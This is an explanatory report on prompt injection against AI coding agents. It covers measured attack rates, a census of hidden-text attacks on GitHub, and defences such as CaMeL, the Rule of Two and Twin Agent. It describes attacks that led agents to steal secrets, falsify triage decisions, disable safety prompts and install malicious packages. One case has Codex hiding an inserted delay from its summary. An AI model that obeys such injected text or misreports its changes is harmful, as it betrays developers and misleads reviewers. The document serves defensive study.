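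On the forum Hacker News, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, responded to Apiiro's findings by arguing that Claude Code excludes the file from Git when creating it, so people must have created and uploaded the exposed copies by hand. GitGuardian's evidence contradicts this. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian checked about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. Apiiro also found that Claude co-authored the change to the file in 539 of 1,105 affected projects. Cherny said that Anthropic was looking for ways to prevent the leaks.

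He also recommended auto mode instead of lists of approved commands, though he accepted a reader's point that the same exposure could occur there. GitGuardian's monthly count fell from 12,535 in April to 959 in October, and the company doesn't know why. Wider use of auto mode might have contributed by reducing the number of saved approvals, but nobody has tested this.

The popular secret scanners gitleaks and TruffleHog both missed 215 of Apiiro's 1,122 files, because a password inside a command often has no recognisable format. Apiiro advises developers to keep secrets in environment variables and to approve patterns instead of exact commands. A pattern keeps the password out of the file, but it also permits commands the developer hasn't seen. For example, a pattern might allow every command that starts with a given program name.

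### The case for treating trust as consent

When developers download a project and run its tests, they already run its author's code with their own permissions. A build script can read an SSH key as easily as an agent can, and nobody considers that a flaw in the build tool. Project files also have to influence an agent, because it learns from them how to build and test the software. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* investigated how attackers could abuse shared settings, but acknowledges that such settings make sense for teams. A vendor that accepted every harmful project as a vulnerability would be taking responsibility for all the software its users might open.

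OpenAI took this view of a report described in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. NVIDIA's researchers built a malicious code library that wrote an AGENTS.md file when Codex installed it. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the developer's program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised library. OpenAI is largely right, since the library's author could already run code and might have changed the program directly. But the misleading summary still adds harm, because a reviewer may rely on it.

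Forever Security accepts much of the same argument. Weizman and Samet write that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch in the Downloads case, and they compare the agent to a browser that correctly displays a phishing page.

The comparison with a build script is least convincing in that case. A website can save a text file but can't run anything on the computer unless the agent acts on that file. The user also trusted the folder before the file was there. The harness could require approval again when a new instruction file appears, much as pinning does when a tool description changes. It could also stop the agent from changing its own machine-wide settings without approval. VS Code adopted a similar limit in 2025 by stopping its agent from editing files outside the open project. So there does seem to be something to patch, even if the model keeps following AGENTS.md.

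Consent also means less if people give it automatically. Weizman told Help Net Security that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" because an agent is unusable in a project the user hasn't trusted, though he gave no figures. A security professional writing for ironPeak describes glancing at each command for half a second before allowing it, and later finding his passwords in a settings file he had published. In January UpGuard (2026) examined 18,470 public settings files of the same kind and found that developers had given Claude Code extensive rights to download, write and delete files without asking.

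This evidence shows that many developers give broad permission, but it doesn't measure how often they approve a harmful command after seeing it. People who publish a private settings file may also be less careful than others. Still, Anthropic lists "reducing prompt fatigue" among the uses of auto mode, so the company evidently doesn't expect users to keep reading every prompt carefully.

### The reports that Anthropic and Microsoft declined in July

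Forever Security tested where the limits of consent lie with a flaw in the browsers built into coding assistants. These browsers let a developer preview a page from a project. The attack started with a project that looked like a dull financial report:

1. The developer trusted the folder and asked the assistant to set up the project as its README described.
2. The assistant offered a link to an HTML file in the project, and the developer clicked it.
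3. The page read files elsewhere on the disk, including SSH keys and npm tokens, and sent them out.

Claude Desktop and VS Code normally confine such a page to its project folder, but their check didn't cover web workers, which are background scripts that a page can start. Codex had no folder check.

Forever reported the flaw to Anthropic on 23 July. Anthropic and Microsoft declined its reports and cited Workspace Trust, the prompt where users choose whether to trust a project. Their best argument is that a trusted project can reach the same files in other ways, such as through a setup script that the agent runs.

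But that argument doesn't fit the companies' own designs. Both had built a check to keep the page inside the project folder, even after the user had trusted the project, and the web worker got around it. A developer who clicks a link to view a report also hasn't approved a command. A way to bypass a limit that the vendor chose to enforce is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, and the 0DIN attack did not bypass any such limit. Codex is less clear, because it had no check to bypass.

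Anthropic's decisions looked inconsistent from the outside. It accepted as valid a report that another company, Noma Security, filed on 24 July, one day after Forever's, though the two reports may have differed in some way that mattered. By 29 October Help Net Security listed only Codex and VS Code as still vulnerable to the attack, so Anthropic had apparently fixed Claude Desktop. OpenAI had not answered the report Forever sent it on 27 July.

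## How often models obey, and how often attackers try (2026)

Researchers built most of the attacks described so far, usually to show that they were possible. These demonstrations don't establish how often real attackers try to inject coding agents or how often the agents obey. Several groups measured one or the other in 2026. Attempts on GitHub seem to be rare. In tests, attack success rates ranged from zero to more than 90 percent, depending on the model, the task and the injected text.

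### A census of hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo published the first large count of real attempts in November 2026. They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives, like the HTML comment in the Gemini CLI issue. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million items. They added about 47.6 million more from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity. GH Archive also includes comments, and it extended their data back to August 2025.

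Searching for typical attack phrases worked badly. In one month of data it produced 123 candidates, and 116 of them were false alarms, mostly coincidental wording or people discussing prompt injection. The researchers therefore searched for concealment instead of wording:

1. A program found 4.9 million items with hidden text, about 3.4 percent of the total.
2. Two language models in turn picked out 13,141 items whose hidden text seemed to address an AI agent.
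3. The researchers removed 7,890 items whose hidden text came from the project's own template, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request.
4. Reviewers read the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281.

The last step mattered most for attacks. The models had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32 of these and found another 11 among items the models had labelled as something milder. The models' count was therefore more than twenty times too high.

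Nakibly and Babo counted 43 attacks, or one in about 3.3 million items. They define an attack as text that tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. They excluded people's tests of their own agents and harmless tests clearly labelled as such.

Almost all the other hidden text was legitimate. Two thirds of the 2,281 items were notes from projects to their own agents, such as a marker one agent posts to claim a task so others skip it. The rest were mostly instructions about the language or tone of AI reviews, or about which parts of a pull request contributors' agents should leave alone. The rate of notes to a project's own agents rose fivefold between June and September, while attacks showed no clear trend.

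Attackers could target these notes, because anyone who can comment can type one. In 10 projects, the researchers found 47 notes that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attacker copy a note that a project really used, and they didn't examine whether the programs that read the notes check who wrote them.

### What the attackers wanted

| Aim | Attacks | Example |
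|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 (44%) | A false update to the labelling agent's instructions in OpenAI's Codex repository, which told it to contact an outside server and print environment variables |
| Use the agent for a side job | 16 (37%) | A feature request for a small Discord game, with a concealed award of a million points to the person who asked |
| Falsify the agent's decision | 8 (19%) | A note telling the triage agent of a Microsoft project that the issue had already passed review |

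One account posted 11 of the 16 attacks in the middle row, all on one day and in its own repositories. These attacks tried to get any agent that took up the issue to star the account's repositories, follow the account and copy the project. Of the other 32 attacks, 19 (59 percent) sought secrets, and that share is probably a better guide to what attackers usually want.

The attackers chose their targets. In 24 cases they addressed a particular agent that the project ran, most often one that sorts new issues. Nineteen attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine attacks, the attacker used the real names of the agent's tools or output fields, which they must have looked up in the project's workflow files.

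Some of these people may have been security researchers, because six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. Nakibly and Babo still count those six, since the services can receive real secrets and the victim can't tell whether the attack is a test. Among the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack, so these were not disposable accounts.

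On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with the hidden text intact. Only one of the targeted projects had deleted the attack it received. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read the instructions months later.

### Attempts that the census leaves out

The census covers only hidden text, and it leaves out instructions in source code, commit messages and files such as AGENTS.md. It would have excluded the issue filed against Cline in January 2026, because that issue's instructions were in the visible title. The Cline issue has a better-documented connection to a real theft than any of the 43. An attacker has little reason to hide instructions when a workflow starts an agent as soon as an issue arrives.

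Coverage was also uneven, because GH Archive held only about 2 percent of GitHub's new issues in August 2026 and the researchers had no other source for comments. Manual review corrected the models' false alarms but couldn't recover attacks the models had missed. So one in 3.3 million is a lower bound on the rate of attempts, and the true rate is unknown.

An average over all of GitHub is also a poor guide to any one project's risk. The Gemini CLI repository received four of the 43 attacks between March and August. Most repositories have no agent reading their issues and presumably received none.

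README files contained even fewer attacks. In the two million most popular repositories, Nakibly and Babo found two different ones, each also present in a renamed copy of the project. One told language models to buy a particular digital token. The other told agents to run a long download and training job without asking the user. Another 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories contained no attacks. These low numbers are unsurprising, since maintainers write READMEs and seldom want to attack their own users.

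### Malicious servers and skills in Ox Security's study

The largest recent count for add-ons comes from the vendor Ox Security, which analysed 542,207 open-source npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22 percent of the MCP servers that Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16 percent ran code during installation or import. Of the flagged skills, 26 percent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none ran code during installation or import.

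These percentages cover only components that Ox already considered suspicious. The magazine doesn't give the number of flagged components, so the figures don't show how common malicious servers or skills are. It also reports that 44 percent of the skills contained instructions for agents to send data out, but doesn't explain why only 26 percent counted as prompt injection or tool poisoning.

Ox found that 82 percent "were malicious in their first observed version". The article doesn't specify what the 82 percent is a share of, but the figure directly follows two others about MCP servers, so it most likely refers to the MCP servers that Ox judged malicious. There is no good reason to apply it to npm packages or skills.

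On that reading, at most 18 percent of the malicious servers started clean and changed later, as the server in Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration did. Pinning an approved description would help only against those servers.

The study may well undercount later changes. The first version of a server that Ox saw may not have been the first one published, and a server that turned malicious after Ox's last visit wouldn't appear at all. Ox also found that 67 percent of the servers ran on their publishers' own machines, where outsiders can't verify the code. The postmark-mcp package had 16 versions before anyone was harmed, and a reviewer who looked only at the first would have found nothing wrong.

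### The 43 attacks replayed against five models

Nakibly and Babo also tested whether the attacks could have worked on current models. They gave each model the issue or pull request as an agent would receive it, with a short prompt describing the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The model could ask to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment. The tools were imitations, and the researchers recorded the model's requests from a single response. They repeated each run without the HTML comments to check whether the hidden text had caused the action.

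| Model | Attacks it obeyed (of 43) | Runs in which it pointed out the injection | Runs with no answer | Runs with no answer after removal of the hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed eight of the attacks (19 percent), one of them only partly. Seven of those eight were aimed at triage agents. The model obeyed four of the eight attempts to falsify a decision but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, perhaps because applying labels is part of a triage agent's normal work. The weakest model here is also a plausible choice for triage, because projects have good reason to use a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every new issue.

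The stronger Claude models often blocked the attack by returning nothing, which also left the issue unsorted. Claude Opus 5.5 returned nothing in six runs even after the researchers had removed the hidden text, so something in the visible text must have stopped it.

The replay used old texts, whose writers had not seen how these models behave and could not revise them after a failure. Each model also gave only one response per attack, so an attack that needed several steps might have got further in a real workflow. The 43 failures don't rule out a low success rate either, since a model that obeyed such texts 5 percent of the time would still have about an 11 percent chance of resisting all 43.

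### What removing hidden comments achieves

With HTML comments removed, no model carried out an attacker's instructions. This was almost certain in advance, because all 43 attacks in the census were in HTML comments. Removing the comments would therefore have stopped every one of them. An attacker can get around this filter by putting instructions in visible text or hiding them elsewhere, as Trail of Bits did with the HTML code for a picture.

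The filter also deletes the hidden notes that projects leave for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, so that the agent loses hidden text from outsiders but keeps what the project's members and bots wrote. A workflow can check this automatically, because GitHub already reports each author's relationship to the project. However, templates put the project's own hidden guidance into outsiders' pull requests, so the filter would have to compare the text with the template before deleting it.

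### Much higher success rates in IssueTrojanBench

Researchers who write their own attacks have had far more success than the replay suggests. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop with malicious issues. They made 696 malicious variants of six genuine issues from two Python projects, according to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*. The variants contained requests for four kinds of harmful action, placed in different locations such as the issue's body, a comment, a PDF or a website.

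The researchers ran all the variants on six combinations of product and model. The agents carried out the harmful action in 2,776 of 4,176 runs, or 66.5 percent. Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026), from a company that sells code review, and Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface*, give more detailed results:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.8% |
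| GPT-5.4 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.1% |

| Requested action | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a malicious package | 96.6% |
| Change the agent's configuration to turn off safety prompts | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that runs later | 59.8% |
| Start thousands of processes | 24.9% |

Routine requests to install a package, like the one in Khan's test of Cline's triage agent, succeeded almost every time. Most of the real attacks in the census instead tried to obtain environment variables, stars or false labels, often through a comment posing as a system message. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two studies' results, but the replay also used newer models, and no study has separated the two causes.

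The rates call for caution because several are identical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same rate in Cursor as in Claude Code, GPT-5.3 Codex had the same rate in Cursor as in Codex Desktop, and five of the six places for the hidden request had a rate of 72.2 percent. Language models usually vary more than that between runs, so the variants probably succeeded or failed in groups. If so, the 4,176 runs contain much less information than the same number of independent runs would. Promptfoo adds that the study used only one task prompt and that the results aren't a ranking of vendors.

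Vaughan, who writes about Codex, notes that the researchers did not test its command-line version, which blocks network access by default, so an agent there could agree to install the package but fail to download it. OpenAI also says in its safety documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex that turning off network access by default "significantly reduces the risk of prompt injection attacks". The sandbox provides this protection, so it is consistent with the high rate at which the model itself obeyed. As Vaughan acknowledges, no independent benchmark has measured how much protection the sandbox adds.

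### Lower rates, and a wide range, in INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a system. Each agent could run any shell command in a real but isolated Linux environment. The Vanderbilt University researchers planted instructions in places the agent would normally look, including configuration files, file names and program output. Their 56 attack scenarios ranged from copying SSH keys to creating administrator accounts.

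Across 26,220 runs without added defences, 19.6 percent of attacks succeeded when scored by a language model, and 15.4 percent when scored by automatic checks of the environment. Success rates for individual models ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 percent under the language model's scoring. The average is not a good estimate for current products because the 19 models tested include GPT-3.5 Turbo and several small open models alongside GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

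More capable models were only slightly safer. The correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its attack success rate was −0.28. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between steps and vulnerability within individual models, so the extra steps, and the longer exposure to hostile text they bring, may not be the cause.

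The user's request can matter as much as the model. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports attacks that placed malicious text in one of a project's test files. The attack succeeded 51.3 percent of the time when the user asked Codex with GPT-5.4 to run the tests, but 5 percent of the time when the user asked it to fix a bug. With the same model in a different harness, OpenCode, the success rate for running the tests was 11.8 percent. Singh and colleagues had found almost no difference between products, but that result may depend on the attacks they chose.

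A published success rate therefore describes a model in one harness, on one kind of task, against one set of attack texts. Isbarov and colleagues give another reason for caution in GitInject, where they found that older simulated benchmarks missed most of the attacks that worked on GitHub.

### The case that training is solving the problem

The best evidence that training helps models resist prompt injection comes from a test in which the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in more than a year of GitHub activity were replayed against five current models. Four of the five resisted every attack. The high attack success rates in MCPTox and SKILL-INJECT came from models released in 2025 or earlier, and in GitInject the newest Claude and GPT models resisted instructions that older ones had followed.

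IssueTrojanBench partly supports this view, because most of the protection came from the models. According to Hyrax, the model recognised and rejected the request in 82.9 percent of the 1,400 runs where the attack failed. Replacing GPT-5.3 Codex with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same product cut the attack success rate by more than half. A vendor that improves its model protects every project that uses it, including those whose maintainers haven't read any security guidance.

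Training might also avoid a problem with strict written rules, which can stop models from completing harmless requests. A well-trained model could in principle judge each case separately. *CARI* (2026) covers attacks through error messages and other output that an agent sees while running a program. With a general warning in the prompt, the attacks succeeded 94.7 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66 percent against GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy against particular actions lowered these rates to 6 and 11.3 percent, but the models then completed only 60.7 and 20.7 percent of harmless requests, because the same action can be legitimate or malicious depending on who asked for it. Nguyen and colleagues had better results from stricter instructions, which cut the average success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 percent on a set of especially effective attacks. The loss of useful work varied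 from model to model.

Progress has been uneven, though. In *Beyond the Payload*, attacks succeeded slightly less often against GPT-5.5 than GPT-5.4 when the user asked Codex to run tests (45 against 51.3 percent), but more often when the user asked it to fix a bug (15 against 5 percent). In GitInject, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored every malicious instruction in pull request text, yet in *CARI* it followed nearly all the malicious error messages despite a warning.

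Nearly all these figures come from fixed texts, which is a more serious problem because a real attacker can study a refusal and try something else. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested, including leading systems with their vendors' defences in place. Participants carried out more than 8,000 successful attacks across 41 scenarios. A low score on a fixed set of texts is still useful, since many attackers will copy published ones.

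### What repetition does to a low success rate

Even a low success rate may not be low enough if an attacker can try many times. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

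1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1 percent and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the chance that any of 100 attempts succeeds below 5 percent, a model would have to obey no more than about one attempt in 2,000. Confirming that rate would take almost 6,000 independent attempts with no successes, far more than the 43 texts in the replay.

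Attempts are often not independent, so the formula can overstate the attacker's chance of success. Suppose a text works every time on 1 percent of projects and never on the others. Its average success rate is 1 percent, but an attacker who sends it to the same project 100 times still has a 1 percent chance, because the later attempts repeat the first result. More generally, if the attacker doesn't know the success rate at a particular project and keeps sending the same text, the formula gives an upper limit on his average chance.

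There is evidence of this effect. Every attack in GitInject succeeded either in all five runs or in none. In SKILL-INJECT, Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed 15.9 percent of plainly harmful instructions in a single attempt. Independence would imply a 58 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts, but the researchers observed 19.4 percent when they put the instruction in five different places. (The two observed figures come from somewhat different sets of instructions.)

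Other models are less consistent, so an attacker whose text fails once may succeed by sending it again. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports repeated tests with a deceptively named package in a project's setup instructions. In Claude Code, Opus detected the deceptive name in all 30 runs, Sonnet in 19 and Haiku in 23.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chances, because attackers learn from failed attempts, which raises p from one attempt to the next. Levi kept changing his request to GitHub's agent until he found that adding one word made it comply. A triage agent that replies in public may explain what it found suspicious, and the attacker can then remove that part. Defenders also learn: a maintainer who sees ten strange issues from one account can block the account, and a vendor can train its next model on the text of failed attacks.

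An attacker can avoid some of that attention by sending one issue to each of many projects. The expected number of successes is the number of projects times the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. At a 1 percent success rate, targeting 1,000 projects would compromise ten agents on average, and each maintainer would see only one odd issue. Nakibly and Babo found no campaign on this scale in the hidden text they examined. The largest batch from one account was the 11 issues that asked for stars.

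## Taking authority away from the agent that reads untrusted text (2025 to 2026)

Even if a model sometimes follows a stranger's instructions, its owner can limit what it can do. In most of the attacks described so far, one agent both read hostile text and held the credentials that made the text dangerous. Many researchers see this combination as the main flaw and propose splitting the agent's powers so that the part that reads strangers' text cannot do serious harm.

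Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the other 1 percent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

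### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta turned this idea into a rule for developers. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with an empty context, so text injected in one session can't influence the next. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must have human supervision or another reliable check.

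Meta gives a hypothetical example for each property a developer might remove:

| Property removed | Agent | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A | A coding agent that works on a company's internal systems | It reads only material whose authors pass a filter |
| B | A web research assistant | Its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins or private data |
| C | A travel assistant | The user confirms each booking, and the assistant can't open web addresses it composed itself |

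An agent can also give up a property partway through a task. For example, it could research a problem on the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Hostile text from the web might still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the files out.

The restriction on the coding agent is much like the lockdown mode of GitHub's MCP server and is just as unsuitable for sorting strangers' bug reports. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits some popular uses poorly, especially background jobs where nobody is available to approve anything.

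The rule also depends on what the developer counts as sensitive. A triage agent with no access to secrets could still close every genuine security report, and the rule covers this case only if the developer treats the issue tracker as a sensitive system. Meta published no measurements of how well the rule works, and it warns that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the hostile text arrives

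In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model has the tools and receives only the user's request, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's output by a name, such as "summary 1", without receiving its contents.

Google DeepMind's researchers found a weakness in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it never read the notes.

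Their own system, CaMeL (2025), adds a conventional program that tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
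3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record its source and who may read it.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the tags. If the address came from an untrusted email and isn't already known, the system can ask the user to approve it.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of the system, describes each policy as an ordinary function that checks the requested call and the tags on its arguments, then allows or denies the call. A persuasive sentence in the email can therefore change the address but not its tag. The tags show the rest of the system whose input is being acted on, which Hardy's compiler had no way to do.

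CaMeL's protection reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated benchmark. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports only 30.9 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 61.9 percent for the same model without a defence. That test let CaMeL retry a failed plan three times instead of the original ten, but the paper puts the result with ten retries at only about 35 percent. The choice of model therefore probably explains most of the difference from 77 percent. CaMeL stopped every attack in the *Twin Agent* test, while 41.5 percent succeeded against the undefended agent.

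CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are predictable. A debugging agent usually has to run a test, read the error and decide what to do next, so it can't write the whole plan in advance. Someone must also write and maintain CaMeL's policies. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that policies need tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email", whereas the meaning of a mouse click depends on what is on the screen. A shell has a similar problem because it is a single tool that can run almost any program.

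### Passing numbers and fixed choices instead of text

A bug-fixing agent needs some information about the bug, even if it never reads the untrusted issue text. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let a quarantined agent pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain a sentence written by an attacker.

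Their bug-fixing system works as follows:

1. The quarantined agent reads the bug report and examines a copy of the project.
2. It fills in a form with the type of bug, the likely size of the repair and the suspicious parts of the code. It identifies each part by a file number and line numbers.
3. A planning agent, which sees the form but not the report, writes three possible repair plans.
4. Another model reads the report and chooses a plan, but returns only the plan's number.
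5. A privileged agent receives the form and the chosen plan, and changes a clean copy of the project.

The researchers tested this with GPT-5.2 on 180 real bugs, adding a sentence to each report that asked the agent to create an unrelated file. The agent created the file 98.9 percent of the time without the defence and never with it. However, the share of bugs it fixed fell from 68.3 percent to 45 percent with the defence.

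The same method did not measurably reduce performance in two simpler applications, a shopping assistant and a calendar assistant. A product review or an email about meeting times is much easier to reduce to a few numbers or fixed choices than a bug report is. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to design the bug-fixing form, so a developer can't simply add this defence to an existing agent.

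### Twin Agent: a short hint at each step

Hu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the system with the form, relaxed the rule against text. In their design, an Explore Agent reads the bug report but can't run anything, while a Safe Agent runs commands and changes the code but can't read the report.

At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters, leaving out any information the Safe Agent already has. A language model separately checks the hints and blocks any that look like prompt injections. The Safe Agent is also instructed to treat hints as untrusted.

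The approach assumes that attackers need long texts to manipulate current models. A hint might say which function returns the wrong value, and the Safe Agent can then investigate the code itself. The researchers compared several designs:

| Test and model | Design | Tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 232 bug reports, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| 232 bug reports, GPT-5.2 | Two agents with no messages between them | 0% | 0% |
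| 232 bug reports, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

On average, Twin Agent apparently removed the loss of usefulness, at about twice the cost per bug. But it solved 66.7 percent of AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace messaging service Slack, compared with 90.5 percent without a defence.

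These attacks used fixed texts, so the researchers also tried one designed for Twin Agent. They used a language model to write and refine short malicious hints, then put a hint in the bug report with an instruction for the Explore Agent to copy it word for word. In a separate test of this step, the Explore Agent copied the hint every time. The Safe Agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of the 232 full runs (4.7 percent).

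Hu and colleagues repeated those 11 runs five times each, and none of the 55 attempts succeeded. They attribute the original successes to chance, which is plausible. But an attacker who can file many issues could still benefit from chance successes. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give the attacker about a 38 percent chance of at least one success.

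Twin Agent therefore offers weaker protection than the form, and Hu and colleagues say it has no formal guarantee. The bug-fixing test also treated only the issue as hostile. The Safe Agent still read the project's files and the output of its own commands, so a malicious README file or error message could reach it directly.

### Adding security rules to the prompt

A simpler approach leaves the agent's authority unchanged and gives the model more instructions. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn examples of known attacks into a security skill of up to 10,000 characters. They included the full text in the system prompt from the start of every session.

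They tested six models on requests to perform harmful actions. The protection depended heavily on how much the operator knew about the threat beforehand:

| Rules in the prompt | Harmful actions carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| Rules for every kind of attack in the test | 43.6% |
| Rules for a related group of attacks | 36.2% |
| Rules for the exact kind of attack | 14.5% |

The 43.6 percent result is the most relevant to general coding agents, because their operators rarely know which attack is coming. At that rate, an attacker who can try again would have little trouble succeeding. Rewording also helped attackers, with one version of the general rules allowing 40.1 percent of ordinary attacks but 47.8 percent when the request included a persona or a hypothetical scenario.

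These tests are only indirectly relevant to prompt injection, because the harmful request was the task given to the agent. Wu and colleagues make no separate claim about instructions hidden in issues or project files. Rules that recognise destructive commands may not help with a request to install a package, because that request is harmful only if the package is harmful.

The rules rarely caused unnecessary refusals. With the version in the table, models declined an average of 0.14 percent of 731 harmless software tasks on safety grounds. But the researchers didn't measure whether agents could still complete those tasks, and a low refusal rate doesn't show that they could. Under the general rules, GPT-oss-120B almost never refused the harmful requests, yet 92.5 percent of its attempts failed.

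The skill adds only about 2,400 tokens to the prompt and needs no second model, so it may be a worthwhile extra precaution. Wu and colleagues recommend a separate check on actions when an operator needs stronger guarantees. Twin Agent also uses a written warning and a detector, and both improved its results, but its main protection comes from keeping the bug report away from the agent that runs commands.

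### Controls for existing workflows

Maintainers can divide an agent's powers without adopting a research system. For agents that outsiders can start, the most useful controls are:

- **A read-only token.** The agent can read the project but can't use the token to change code, issues or releases.
- **Short-lived credentials for one repository.** GitHub's standard token already meets both conditions, but a personal access token may not. For releases, trusted publishing supplies a short-lived credential. An attacker can still misuse such credentials while the job is running.
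- **No secrets in the agent's environment.** Removing them only from the shell is not enough, as the attacks on Google's and GitHub's agents showed. It is safer to keep a secret on another machine, or in a proxy that adds it to approved requests after they leave the agent's sandbox.
- **Restricted network access.** The agent can contact only the services it needs. Each permitted site must be one that an attacker can't use to receive data, which is harder than it sounds, as the attack through Hugging Face's download counts showed.
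- **Human approval at the privileged step.** A person approves the release or the change to the main code, instead of every command that leads up to it. Fewer prompts should reduce the habit of approving without reading, though the person still needs to see exactly what will happen.

Few public workflows seem to have such protection. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 881 workflows in which outsiders' text could reach an agent and found an effective guard in only 56 (6.4 percent). A safeguard built into the vendor's action helped in 335 (38 percent), so at least 490 had neither. In many of the vulnerable workflows, the only defense was an instruction telling the agent to ignore prompt injection.

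The study recommends giving the agent an issue's number instead of pasting its text into the prompt, so that the text arrives as the result of a tool call. This helps, but it wasn't enough to protect Claude Code Action in Daelman's research. The study's other main recommendation, which is more reliable, is to have a program check the agent's output against a fixed list, such as the project's existing labels, before another part of the workflow uses it.

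### GitHub's split between proposing and writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows build this separation into the product. The agent runs with read-only permissions and produces a structured request, for example to add a comment or open a pull request. A separate job with write permission checks that the workflow's author allowed that kind of request, then carries it out.

An injected instruction can therefore change what the agent proposes, but it can't give the agent the write token. The second job can also limit the type and number of changes. The two jobs must not share anything else that could carry instructions, such as the folder OpenAI's two agents shared.

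Checking the type of a request does not make its contents safe. In the GitLost attack, the workflow published private text in a comment, which was a permitted type of request. Under the Rule of Two, the workflow as a whole has all three properties, even though the agent can't write anything itself. A developer has to apply the rule to the whole workflow, including the jobs that act on the agent's output.

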